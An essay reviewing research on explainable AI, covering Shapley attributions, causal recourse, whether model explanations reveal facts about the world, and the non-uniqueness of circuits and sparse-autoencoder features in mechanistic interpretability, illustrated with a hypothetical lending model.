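Part of this result comes from how the attributions were interpreted. In one of the two tasks, a larger attribution was taken as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This fails even for R. Income's share for the first applicant is −2 because the applicant's income is below average, but raising it would raise the score. The experiment is good evidence against a common way of using attributions, but weaker evidence about what a careful user could learn from them.

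In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction alone does not. Marginal SHAP values are not informative about decision trees of unlimited size, but they are if the user knows that the tree has only a few levels. Counterfactuals are likewise informative only if the user knows a limit on how quickly the output can change. A lender could therefore make the same explanation more useful by stating the type and complexity of its model.

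Users who can run the model can test it directly, without an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs, which is a lot for one applicant, would be enough to check whether changing ten features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. The check would never raise a false alarm and would find a real effect over 90% of the time, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly.

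### Stating the question

Defenders of attribution can accept all these results and argue that the conflicting answers are to different questions. In the position paper *We need to explain our explanations*, Pliatsika proposes that every Shapley explanation come with a "Shapley question" that specifies the outcome, the features and the reference group. For example, age could be a major reason for a 75-year-old man's risk of death compared with the whole population, but not compared with men of his age.

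The two removal rules also answer different questions about the first applicant:

- **Marginal:** How much does the model's score change, on average, if we enter this applicant's account history and draw the other input from all applicants?
- **Conditional:** How much does our estimate of the score change, on average, when we learn this applicant's account history?

For R, the answer to the marginal question is 0, because R doesn't use account history. The answer to the conditional question is −0.9, because someone with a poor account history probably has a low income, which R does use. Both answers are correct, since the questions are different.

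Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so asking which of two methods is correct usually makes no sense until somebody states those assumptions. They list five choices that can affect the result, including what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the case with. As a remedy, they propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Pliatsika suggests that an explanation come with a short card listing the developer's choices for the recipient.

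This reply works well against the charge that Shapley values are meaningless, but the choice of question then becomes the problem. A lender that uses Q could report the conditional share of −0.8 for account history, which looks sensible, without disclosing that Q rewards a poor account history. A card labelled "conditional rule" would be accurate, but few applicants would understand what it concealed. Pliatsika leaves to future research which choices suit which users and which are open to manipulation.

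Researchers could test the reply on models with known formulas, including some with correlated features and some with suppressors. Several teams would independently calculate attributions from the same model, data and written question, and their answers should differ by no more than sampling error. Income's marginal share under Q, for example, would be −3, with a standard error of 0.3 for 100 reference applicants and 0.03 for 10,000. If one team reported +1 for account history and another −0.8, the written question would not have been precise enough.

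The researchers would also have to test whether the answer helps people, since agreement between the teams would not show that. They could ask volunteers to predict how a model's decision would change if particular inputs changed. Some would see only the attribution, some would also see the question it answers, and others would be able to run the model themselves. Defenders would have good support if seeing the question made people's predictions clearly more accurate. If running the model helped much more, a lender that wants to show applicants how to get a loan should let them try out changes instead of giving them an attribution.

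## Whether explaining an accurate model explains the world

In the lending example, only income affects repayment. Yet an applicant who tries different inputs to P will find that improving account history by just over one unit would secure the loan. That describes P correctly, and P predicts repayment well, but the applicant would be wrong to infer that a better account history makes people repay more. Learning about borrowers from P therefore requires something besides accuracy and a correct description of P.

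Scientists face this problem more often than lenders do. Boge (2025), in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, argues that when scientists explain a model, they ultimately want to understand a phenomenon. But Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that "explanation" in explainable AI generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

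### The link between a model and its target

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan thinks that not knowing how a large neural network works is usually a smaller obstacle to understanding a phenomenon than "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Sullivan starts with a model simple enough to run by hand. The economist Thomas Schelling put two types of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other type, Schelling moved it to the nearest empty square. The board ended up segregated, although each coin needed only 30% of its neighbours to match. This is a how-possibly explanation, because it identifies something that could cause segregation. For a how-actually explanation, which identifies what does cause it in real cities, researchers needed evidence that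 real people move for such reasons, and tracking each coin more closely would not have provided it. They found some evidence, though limited, only years later.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first identifies melanomas from photographs. Doctors know a great deal about how melanomas look, so the link is strong, at least for the light skin in most of the training images. Deep Patient, which predicts dozens of diseases from medical records, has a weaker link. It was surprisingly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, which makes the frequency of tests uninformative. If so, the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.

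The link between model and world is weakest for a network that guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time, and a gay woman from a straight woman 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and facial features. But the network also relied on grooming and on the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

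The three networks are equally opaque, so opacity can't be why we learn more from one than from another. Opacity could still matter, because assessing a link often requires some knowledge of the model. Critics were able to object to the conclusions about hormones because somebody had worked out that the network relied on grooming. Sullivan allows for this in later work, arguing that the higher-level features a model relies on matter more than its inner details. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) challenges Sullivan's account and treats machine-learned models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without describing what produces them.

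A model can also lead people to an explanation that it doesn't contain. Lawler and Sullivan, in *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, define a model explanation as one whose core content is the same as the model's. A model-induced explanation is one that people reach largely by building or using a model. For example, honeybees often leave a food source before their honey stomachs are full. Biologists explained this with a model that assumes an arbitrarily large population and no overlap between generations. Their explanation is that bees maximise their energy efficiency instead of their rate of energy intake. This explanation doesn't include the model's unrealistic population, so Lawler and Sullivan call it model-induced.

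"Repayment depends on income and not on account history" has the same core content as R. A lender that had only P and Q could reach this explanation by noticing that the two are equally accurate, wondering whether account history matters, and running an experiment. The explanation would then be model-induced, even though both formulas contradict it and the lender would believe it because of the experiment.

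### What accuracy and faithfulness leave out

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that however reliable a model is and however faithful an explanation of it is, the two together are not enough to justify a claim about a phenomenon's structure (its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation). We judge reliability by comparing predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison uses any information about how the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

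They argue from three cases, the first of which involves a false cue that further testing can expose. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. As in several earlier studies, the positive and negative images came from different sources. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore helped to predict the diagnosis.

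DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but frequently highlighted laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. To check this, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. The maps were accurate about the network, but the researchers' networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

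The new data were useful because the false cue was no longer correlated with the disease. Similarly, P's error would rise in a market where income and account history were uncorrelated, and the lender would learn that P's accuracy had depended on the correlation.

Oh and Jin next consider a false cue that holds in every population researchers can test, and they suggest patient positioning as a possible example. DeGrave and colleagues' networks also relied on positioning, which differed between positive and negative images in both the original dataset and the Spanish one. Some of the performance the networks kept on the Spanish dataset may therefore have come from positioning.

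Suppose one network detects disease and another detects positioning, and disease and positioning always go together in the available images. The networks then make identical predictions and get identical test scores. If positioning didn't match disease at another hospital, the second network would perform worse on images from there and the researchers would discover the problem, as they did with the markers. But in this case the two go together at every hospital the researchers can reach, so collecting more images doesn't help.

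It would help to have an X-ray of a sick patient positioned the way healthy patients usually are. Researchers could make one by editing an image, or look for a ward that positions everybody the same way. In both cases, they would first have to suspect positioning and know how to separate it from disease.

A faithful explanation is more useful here than Oh and Jin's argument might suggest. Test scores don't distinguish the two networks, but a good saliency map could, since it would highlight the lungs for one and perhaps the shoulders for the other. The map wouldn't show that shoulders are irrelevant to COVID-19, but a radiologist would know. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should insist on explanations before using such models.

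In Oh and Jin's last case, a network gives the right output for every input and relies on no false cue. Another network could produce the same outputs through different internal steps, and at most one of the two might work as the phenomenon does. Both could have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who happened to have the matching network and believed that it matched would be right only by luck, because the same evidence would have supported the same belief about the other network, where it would be false. More data couldn't show which network matches, because their outputs are always the same.

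R computes 2·x₁ directly. Another model could, for example, compute 3·x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂ separately, then subtract the second from the first. Its output is always 2·x₁, but a faithful description of its steps would include account history (x₂), which plays no part in repayment.

This case proves less than the other two because it concerns only the steps inside a model. Marginal Shapley values depend only on inputs and outputs, so they would give account history a share of zero in both versions. And if a model matched the phenomenon for every input, including combinations that arise only when somebody intervenes, it would correctly predict the effect of changing any input. That is part of what Oh and Jin mean by structure. But in practice, researchers could confirm such a match only by intervening on the phenomenon, so they would still need evidence beyond the model's record on past cases.

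One could instead build known causal structure into a model before training it. Oh and Jin reply that the structure then comes from the person who built the model, not from the model's reliability or the faithfulness of its explanation. That is true, but we can still learn from such a model. A lender that already knew account history had no effect on repayment could leave it out and then learn from the data how strongly repayment depends on income.

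### Explanations as hypotheses

Oh and Jin accept that explaining a reliable model can suggest how a phenomenon might work. They attribute a similar position to the philosopher Carlos Zednik, who recommends explainable AI as a tool for scientific exploration. On this view, Deep Patient is valuable because it points to patterns in medical records that researchers can test. Oh and Jin add that even a hypothesis is worth taking seriously only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or is at least testable. Otherwise, nothing distinguishes it from an accident of the training data.

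The choice of model still matters when explanations are only hypotheses. P leads to the hypothesis that a good account history increases repayment, and Q leads to the hypothesis that it reduces repayment. The lender could test both, but a laboratory often can't follow up every lead. In Bensmail's cancer study, two reasonable ranges of settings pointed to mostly different new genes for follow-up. A researcher could prioritize findings that hold across many good models, as Hancox-Li recommends, although models that share data can make the same mistakes.

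### Which summaries describe the data

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that an explanation that summarizes an accurate model in the right way can estimate a property of the phenomenon, with a margin of error, as long as the question is about association and not causes.

Their argument starts from what the best possible model would compute. If training minimises squared error, the best model gives the average outcome for people with each combination of features. If it minimises absolute error, the best model gives the median. A real model only approximates this, and its individual weights may mean nothing, but its outputs as a whole still contain information about the data. To extract it, Freiesleben and colleagues recommend five steps:

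1. State the question precisely.
2. Check that the best possible model could answer it, perhaps with additional information about how the features are distributed.
3. Choose a summary that would give the right answer for the best model and nearly the right answer for a model close to it.
4. Estimate that summary from the data.
5. Calculate how far off the estimate could be.

They illustrate this with data on students in Portuguese schools. A neural network predicted mathematics grades from all the available features. To estimate the expected mathematics grade for a given grade in Portuguese, they averaged the network's predictions over students with that Portuguese grade. The margin of error was narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, and much wider outside that range, where there were few students. Most of the uncertainty came from the network rather than the averaging.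 The calculation assumes that training would find the best model on average, which nobody can test.

The same kind of average works well for the lender. If the features are normally distributed, people with an account history of x₂ have an average income of 0.9·x₂, so P's average score for them is 0.9·x₂ + x₂ = 1.9·x₂. The correct figure is 1.8·x₂.

| Difference in expected repayment | Correct answer | P | Q | R |
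|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per unit of income, if we know nothing else | 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Per unit of account history, if we know nothing else | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Per unit of account history, among people with the same income | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

P and Q give nearly the same answers in the first two rows but contradictory answers in the last. Across all the weighted sums within a tolerance of 0.2, the answer in the second row ranges from about 1.35 to 2.25, and in the last row from −1.03 to 1.03. Whether a model's arbitrariness matters therefore depends partly on the question. The averages in the first two rows hardly distinguish P from Q, so they are useless to an auditor but reliable for someone studying borrowers.

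Freiesleben and colleagues explain this by contrasting an auditor with a scientist. An auditor is suspicious of a model and may want to test it on unrealistic inputs. A scientist who wants to learn from a model should first audit it, and then use only summaries based on realistic cases. They also advise against using a model where a simpler method would do. For example, the lender could estimate the second row directly from past borrowers' records. A model is more useful when the features are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future.

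*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that a popular importance score, the increase in a model's error when a feature is scrambled, can be high for a feature with no connection to the outcome. In its example, a model predicts the difference between a feature and an exact copy of it, which is always zero. The outcome is pure noise with an average of zero, unrelated to either feature, so no model could do better. Scrambling one of the two features triples the error from 1 to 3.

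Ewald and colleagues compare scrambling a feature with retraining the model without it. For the lender, scrambling account history raises P's error from 4.2 to 6, but dropping it and retraining would produce R, whose error is only 4. The increase shows that P uses account history, while R shows that the lender can predict repayment without it. They conclude that no single score can measure more than one type of association.

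### Three claims about account history

"Account history matters" could mean at least three things in the lending example, and each requires different evidence.

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use it? | P and Q do, in opposite directions, and R doesn't | The formula, or tests that change the model's inputs |
| Does it predict repayment? | Yes on its own, but it adds nothing once income is known | Records of past borrowers |
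| Would changing it change repayment? | No | An experiment, or records combined with causal assumptions |

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes such distinctions precise by defining when a feature is irrelevant in each sense. A feature is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it. It is statistically irrelevant if it carries no information about the outcome, either on its own or once the other features are known. It is causally irrelevant if setting it to different values would not change the distribution of outcomes.

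They also prove that some of these senses coincide under certain conditions. For example, a randomly assigned feature is causally irrelevant exactly when it carries no information on its own. Account histories are not randomly assigned. Borrowers with higher incomes tend to have better ones, so account history can predict repayment without affecting it.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe situations in which a model of past records does support a causal claim. In one of them, the records include whatever makes a feature and the outcome correlate, and the model is close to the best possible. The lender's records include income, the only reason account history and repayment correlate, so R's coefficient of zero for account history is also the correct causal answer. P gives the wrong answer because it is not close enough to the best model. Errors in the records could make even the best model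 give the wrong causal answer, as in the earlier example with inaccurate income figures.

Confusing these claims can lead to bad advice. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, object that some recommended actions reverse a model's decision without improving the real outcome. They write, "To recommend such actions is to recommend fooling the predictor." If the first applicant improves account history by just over one unit, P grants the loan, but expected repayment stays at −2. If the applicant raises income by just over a third of a unit, Q grants the loan, but expected repayment rises only to about −1.3, still below the lender's threshold of −1. Raising income by just over half a unit satisfies R and brings expected repayment above the threshold.

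König and colleagues want lenders to recommend only actions that actually improve the outcome, and to design decision systems that stay accurate after people act on the advice. The method requires correct causal knowledge. Without it, the advice could also make the model less accurate, a danger that *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) emphasises. If every applicant followed P's advice and improved account history by one unit, all of P's scores would rise by one point while repayment stayed the same, and P's expected squared error would increase from 4.2 to 5.2.

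A lender may not be able to avoid this problem by choosing a better model. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) cites earlier work on a conflict between three goals: encouraging real improvement, predicting accurately and recovering the true mechanism. The conflict disappears only where all the causes can be measured. If income were missing from the records, for example, account history would help predict repayment, but rewarding people for improving it would not make them repay more.

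### Evidence from outside the model

To support a claim about association, a lender needs an accurate model, records that represent the people it wants to know about, and a summary that suits the question. For claims about causes or mechanisms, Oh and Jin list several kinds of outside evidence: independent theory, similar systems whose structure is known, earlier support for the proposed mechanism, and interventions on the phenomenon itself. Sullivan suggests clinical trials, long-term studies, and further statistical models for Deep Patient, and lets each field decide how much evidence is enough.

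The lender could settle the disagreement between P and Q by lending to 2,000 applicants and helping a randomly chosen half improve their account histories by one unit without changing their incomes. If P's formula described the effect on repayment, that half would repay one unit more on average than the other half, and if Q's did, they would repay one unit less. The difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 0.13, so a result near zero would rule out both formulas. This experiment would work where more of the usual records might not, because it would produce applicants whose account histories are better than expected for their incomes.

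A result near zero would justify the claim that improving account history makes little or no difference to how much such applicants repay, but not a claim about income. If job security raised both income and repayment, a pay rise might increase repayment by less than R's coefficient of 2 implies. To test this, the lender could compare borrowers whose employer raised everyone's pay with borrowers at a firm that didn't, if it had good reason to think the two groups' jobs were equally secure.

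## Whether looking inside the network removes the problem

Attributions and counterfactuals usually depend only on how a model's inputs affect its output. Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the calculation in between. This seems to remove the ambiguity, because a trained network performs one definite calculation and researchers can read every number in it. Oh and Jin accept that such a description is more informative than an attribution about the network, but not about borrowers. Even so, a lender with the one true account of how its network produced a refusal would no longer have to choose between Shapley values.

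Nobody could follow a complete list of the network's multiplications, so researchers look for shorter descriptions. The same calculation can have many such descriptions.

### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from earlier layers and passes on a result, its activation. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that can produce some behaviour without the rest of the network. To find one, researchers replace a component's activation with zero, or with its value on a different input, and keep the component if the output changes.

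Single neurons are often hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to describe the first one's activations in other terms. If x is the list of activations in one layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + … + zₘ·dₘ,

where each d is a fixed pattern of activation and nearly all the z's are zero for any one input. There are usually many more patterns than neurons. Researchers name a pattern after the inputs that activate it, such as percentages or legal citations. They call these patterns features, but they are internal features of the network, not inputs such as income.

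Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing x accurately from few patterns, which doesn't guarantee that the network uses those patterns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two internal features always occur together, no method of this kind can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The lender has a milder version of this problem with income and account history.

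### Thousands of accounts of one tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation of a network meets the field's own standards. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to state which logical steps the network performs and where it performs them.

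They first ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for logical readings of each circuit's neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0.1 when both inputs are 0 to 0.5 when one of them is 1 and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 0.7. Either reading is valid as long as the later neurons fit it too. The circuits had an average of 536 valid readings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

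They also did the reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry it out. They took neurons' values from one input, inserted them while the network processed another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms on this network, and both passed perfectly. There were 159 ways of matching them to the neurons.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four functions. Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. In a network that distinguished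 handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These networks are far smaller than a language model, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) shows that a language model can also have several circuits that overlap little and are each faithful to the same behaviour.

P and Q are different models, but all 45,500 explanations are of one fixed network. If the lender looks inside the network, it therefore has to choose between explanations as well as between models.

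### When different circuits are both right

Some of these accounts conflict less than one would expect from the numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example that is easy to restate as a loan decision. Suppose a network has two internal units, A and B. Both switch on when an applicant's income is low, and the network refuses the loan if either is on. If 20% of applicants have low incomes, the four possible circuits mispredict the following shares of the network's decisions.

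| Circuit | Network left alone | A forced on | B forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| B only | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If researchers only observe the network's decisions, three circuits fit perfectly: one with unit A, one with unit B, and one with both. Choosing the smallest leaves the two single-unit circuits, and nothing favours one over the other. Forcing each unit on in turn singles out the circuit with both units, because the network refuses everyone in both tests and only that circuit predicts this.

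Unit A is enough to produce the refusals, and so is unit B. These claims conflict only if someone presents each unit as the whole mechanism. An engineer who took A for the whole mechanism might switch it off to stop the refusals and find that B still produced them.

*Dead Salmons* calls an interpretability question identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations answers it best. Adding interventions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will shrink it.

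Circuits can also look different while performing the same calculation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one copying task, in which a model that had seen A B C D had to continue a later A B C with D. They varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words used different connections, and so did circuits from repeated searches with equally common words. But connections found with words of one frequency also helped with words of another, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When several sets of connections can perform the same calculation, small chance differences in the search can determine which set it keeps.

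Some differences between circuits do matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on the other. Researchers therefore need to test each of two circuits on the other's inputs before calling them rival explanations.

### One network, different internal features

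In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other and counted the pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

Two autoencoders for the language model Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 internal features, had only 30% of those features in common. Two for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. In a comparison of nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but some unshared ones also had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Each run had therefore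 missed meaningful features that another run found.

These percentages depend on the autoencoder. Longer training raised the overlap and larger dictionaries lowered it. Earlier studies reported over 90% overlap for smaller autoencoders of an older design. Since the network never changed, all the disagreement came from the method used to examine it, as it did when SHAP produced different results with different background cases.

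Agreement between autoencoders wouldn't prove them right, either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns, some much rarer than others. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the patterns, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Two autoencoders could therefore agree on the common patterns and both miss most of the rest.

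### Tests on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so researchers can use it to check whether an explanation depends on learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* popularised this idea in 2018. In one experiment, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. Saliency maps based on plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same, even though the network could no longer recognise anything. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

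*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. In a picture of a single object, the edges and the relevant pixels largely overlap, which may be why the original test was so hard to pass.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and randomised copies of them. A language model described each internal feature from example texts, then tried to use the description to recognise which words activated the feature. The feature's score measured how well this worked. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was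 wider for smaller models.

Random networks probably score well because text already has structure. A rare word enters the network as the same numbers each time, so even random weights respond to it consistently, and a feature that detects a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few words. In trained networks, features became less tied to particular words in later layers, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

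An autoencoder's high score is evidence that a network has learned something only if that score is more likely with learning than without. If the autoencoder would score high nine times out of ten both on a network that had learned something and on a random one, a high score gives no reason to think that the network has learned anything.

The description could still be true. Suppose the lender deploys an untrained model by mistake, and its random weights compute 0.4·x₁ − 1.1·x₂. The first applicant, at (−1, −1), gets a score of 0.7 and a loan. The attribution is −0.4 for income and +1.1 for account history. Both numbers are correct, and an engineer investigating the mistake would need them. But they don't describe anything the model learned, and the model's expected squared error of 10.9 is worse than the 8 that comes from predicting average repayment for everyone. Heap and colleagues similarly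 allow that autoencoders might faithfully describe the simple processing in a random network.

Guided backpropagation has a worse problem, because a map that barely changes when the network's calculation changes completely can't accurately describe the network both before and after the change. When two different sets of internal features score equally well, both may be accurate, and the weakness is in the score.

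*Dead Salmons* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised versions, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

Simple classifiers could predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of the trained language model BERT better than by guessing. However, they did not do significantly better than classifiers using activations from 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the trained network's middle layers gave better results than the random networks. For the locations of places, its final layers were clearly better. Some methods separate trained networks from random ones more sharply. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports scores of 0.76 to 0.84 for three trained language models and 0.60 to 0.68 for untrained ones, where 0.5 is chance.

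### Interventions that change behaviour

Defenders of mechanistic interpretability can reply that their best evidence is a successful intervention, not a score. The company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) ran similar experiments with groups of 12 neurons, small enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

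In one experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions. Zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly constant. The model's performance depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they stored the answer.

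The other experiment used two-step questions, such as the riddle. Yavuz took the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the first step alone, whose answer in the riddle's case was "Simba", and copied them into the two-step question. This made three models switch to the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions, while copying random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, at least two groups of neurons with none in common could each cause the switch. This was less common when the model was confident of its original answer, but Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results. Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was disruption.

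These interventions show that the neurons can change the answer, but they don't rule out that other neurons could too, or that these neurons also affect other tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models. For circuits made of large components, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by about as much as disabling another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task but much less consistent within that task.

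Korznikov and colleagues found that ordinary autoencoders and ones with partly random components scored almost the same on a standard editing test, at 0.72 and 0.73 respectively. In one version of the partly random autoencoders, each pattern could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, and the other parts trained normally. The result shows that successful editing isn't enough to identify the right patterns, but it doesn't show that the patterns are meaningless.

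### Internal features shared by separate networks

If separately trained networks developed the same internal features, an explanation would no longer depend on which training run the lender used. This applies Hancox-Li's argument from agreement to the inside of the network. Makou and colleagues cite studies from 2024 that found consistent circuits for one grammatical task across Pythia models of different sizes, and components called successor heads in several model families. These findings are encouraging but cover only a few behaviours, and a network that contains a familiar circuit may also contain other circuits for the same behaviour.

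A comparison of internal features across networks would need two baselines. The first is how much networks with random weights share. Two such networks reading the same text may both have features that detect single words, so trained networks would have to share more than that. The second is how much the features found by two autoencoders overlap when both are trained on the same network. This overlap can be as low as 30%, so finding a 30% overlap between two separate networks would not show that the networks differ.

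### Whether the account has to be unique

Some researchers would settle for a useful account. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. In the network with units A and B, either unit alone predicts every decision, which is enough for someone who only wants to anticipate refusals but not for the engineer who wants to stop them. *Dead Salmons* accepts that the purpose determines the question, but asks researchers to report every account that fits ("either unit is enough") instead of picking one arbitrarily.

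### Controls that separate a discovery from an artefact

Suppose the lender's engineers say that 12 neurons in its network detect low income and cause refusals. They could be wrong in several ways, and each needs its own control.

| Control | Result that would support the engineers |
|---|---|
| Disable many random sets of 12 neurons from the same layers | Few sets change as many refusals |
| Copy in activations from applicants with the same income but different account histories | Decisions stay the same |
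| Copy in activations from applicants with higher incomes | Refusals become acceptances |
| Disable 12 neurons that the same search links to account history | Refusals for low income change much less |
| Repeat the search on randomised copies of the network | The effects are weaker or inconsistent |
| Run the search on a network with a known mechanism | The search finds that mechanism |

The first control needs more than one random set. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) identified six of a particle-physics network's 16 attention heads as a circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the circuit scored 0.953, against an average of 0.869 for 200 random sets of six heads. Eight of the random sets did at least as well as the circuit, so comparing it with only one could have made it look either unique or no better than a random choice.

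Income is an input, so even a randomised copy of the network will have neurons that track it, and finding such neurons doesn't show that the network learned anything. Randomised copies would not consistently refuse people because of low incomes, so the engineers should compare how these neurons affect refusals in the trained network and in the copies. Twenty randomised copies are enough for a p-value just under 0.05, and they require no retraining.

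The last control checks whether the search can detect a real difference. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests circuit methods partly on models whose computation researchers already know. Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and checked that their method detected the difference. They also warn against testing a circuit with more connections than the search selected, because keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

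If the 12 neurons pass, the engineers can say that this network uses them to refuse people with low incomes. To claim that networks trained on the lender's data generally work this way, they would have to retrain with new seeds and look for neurons with the same function, which would probably be in different places.
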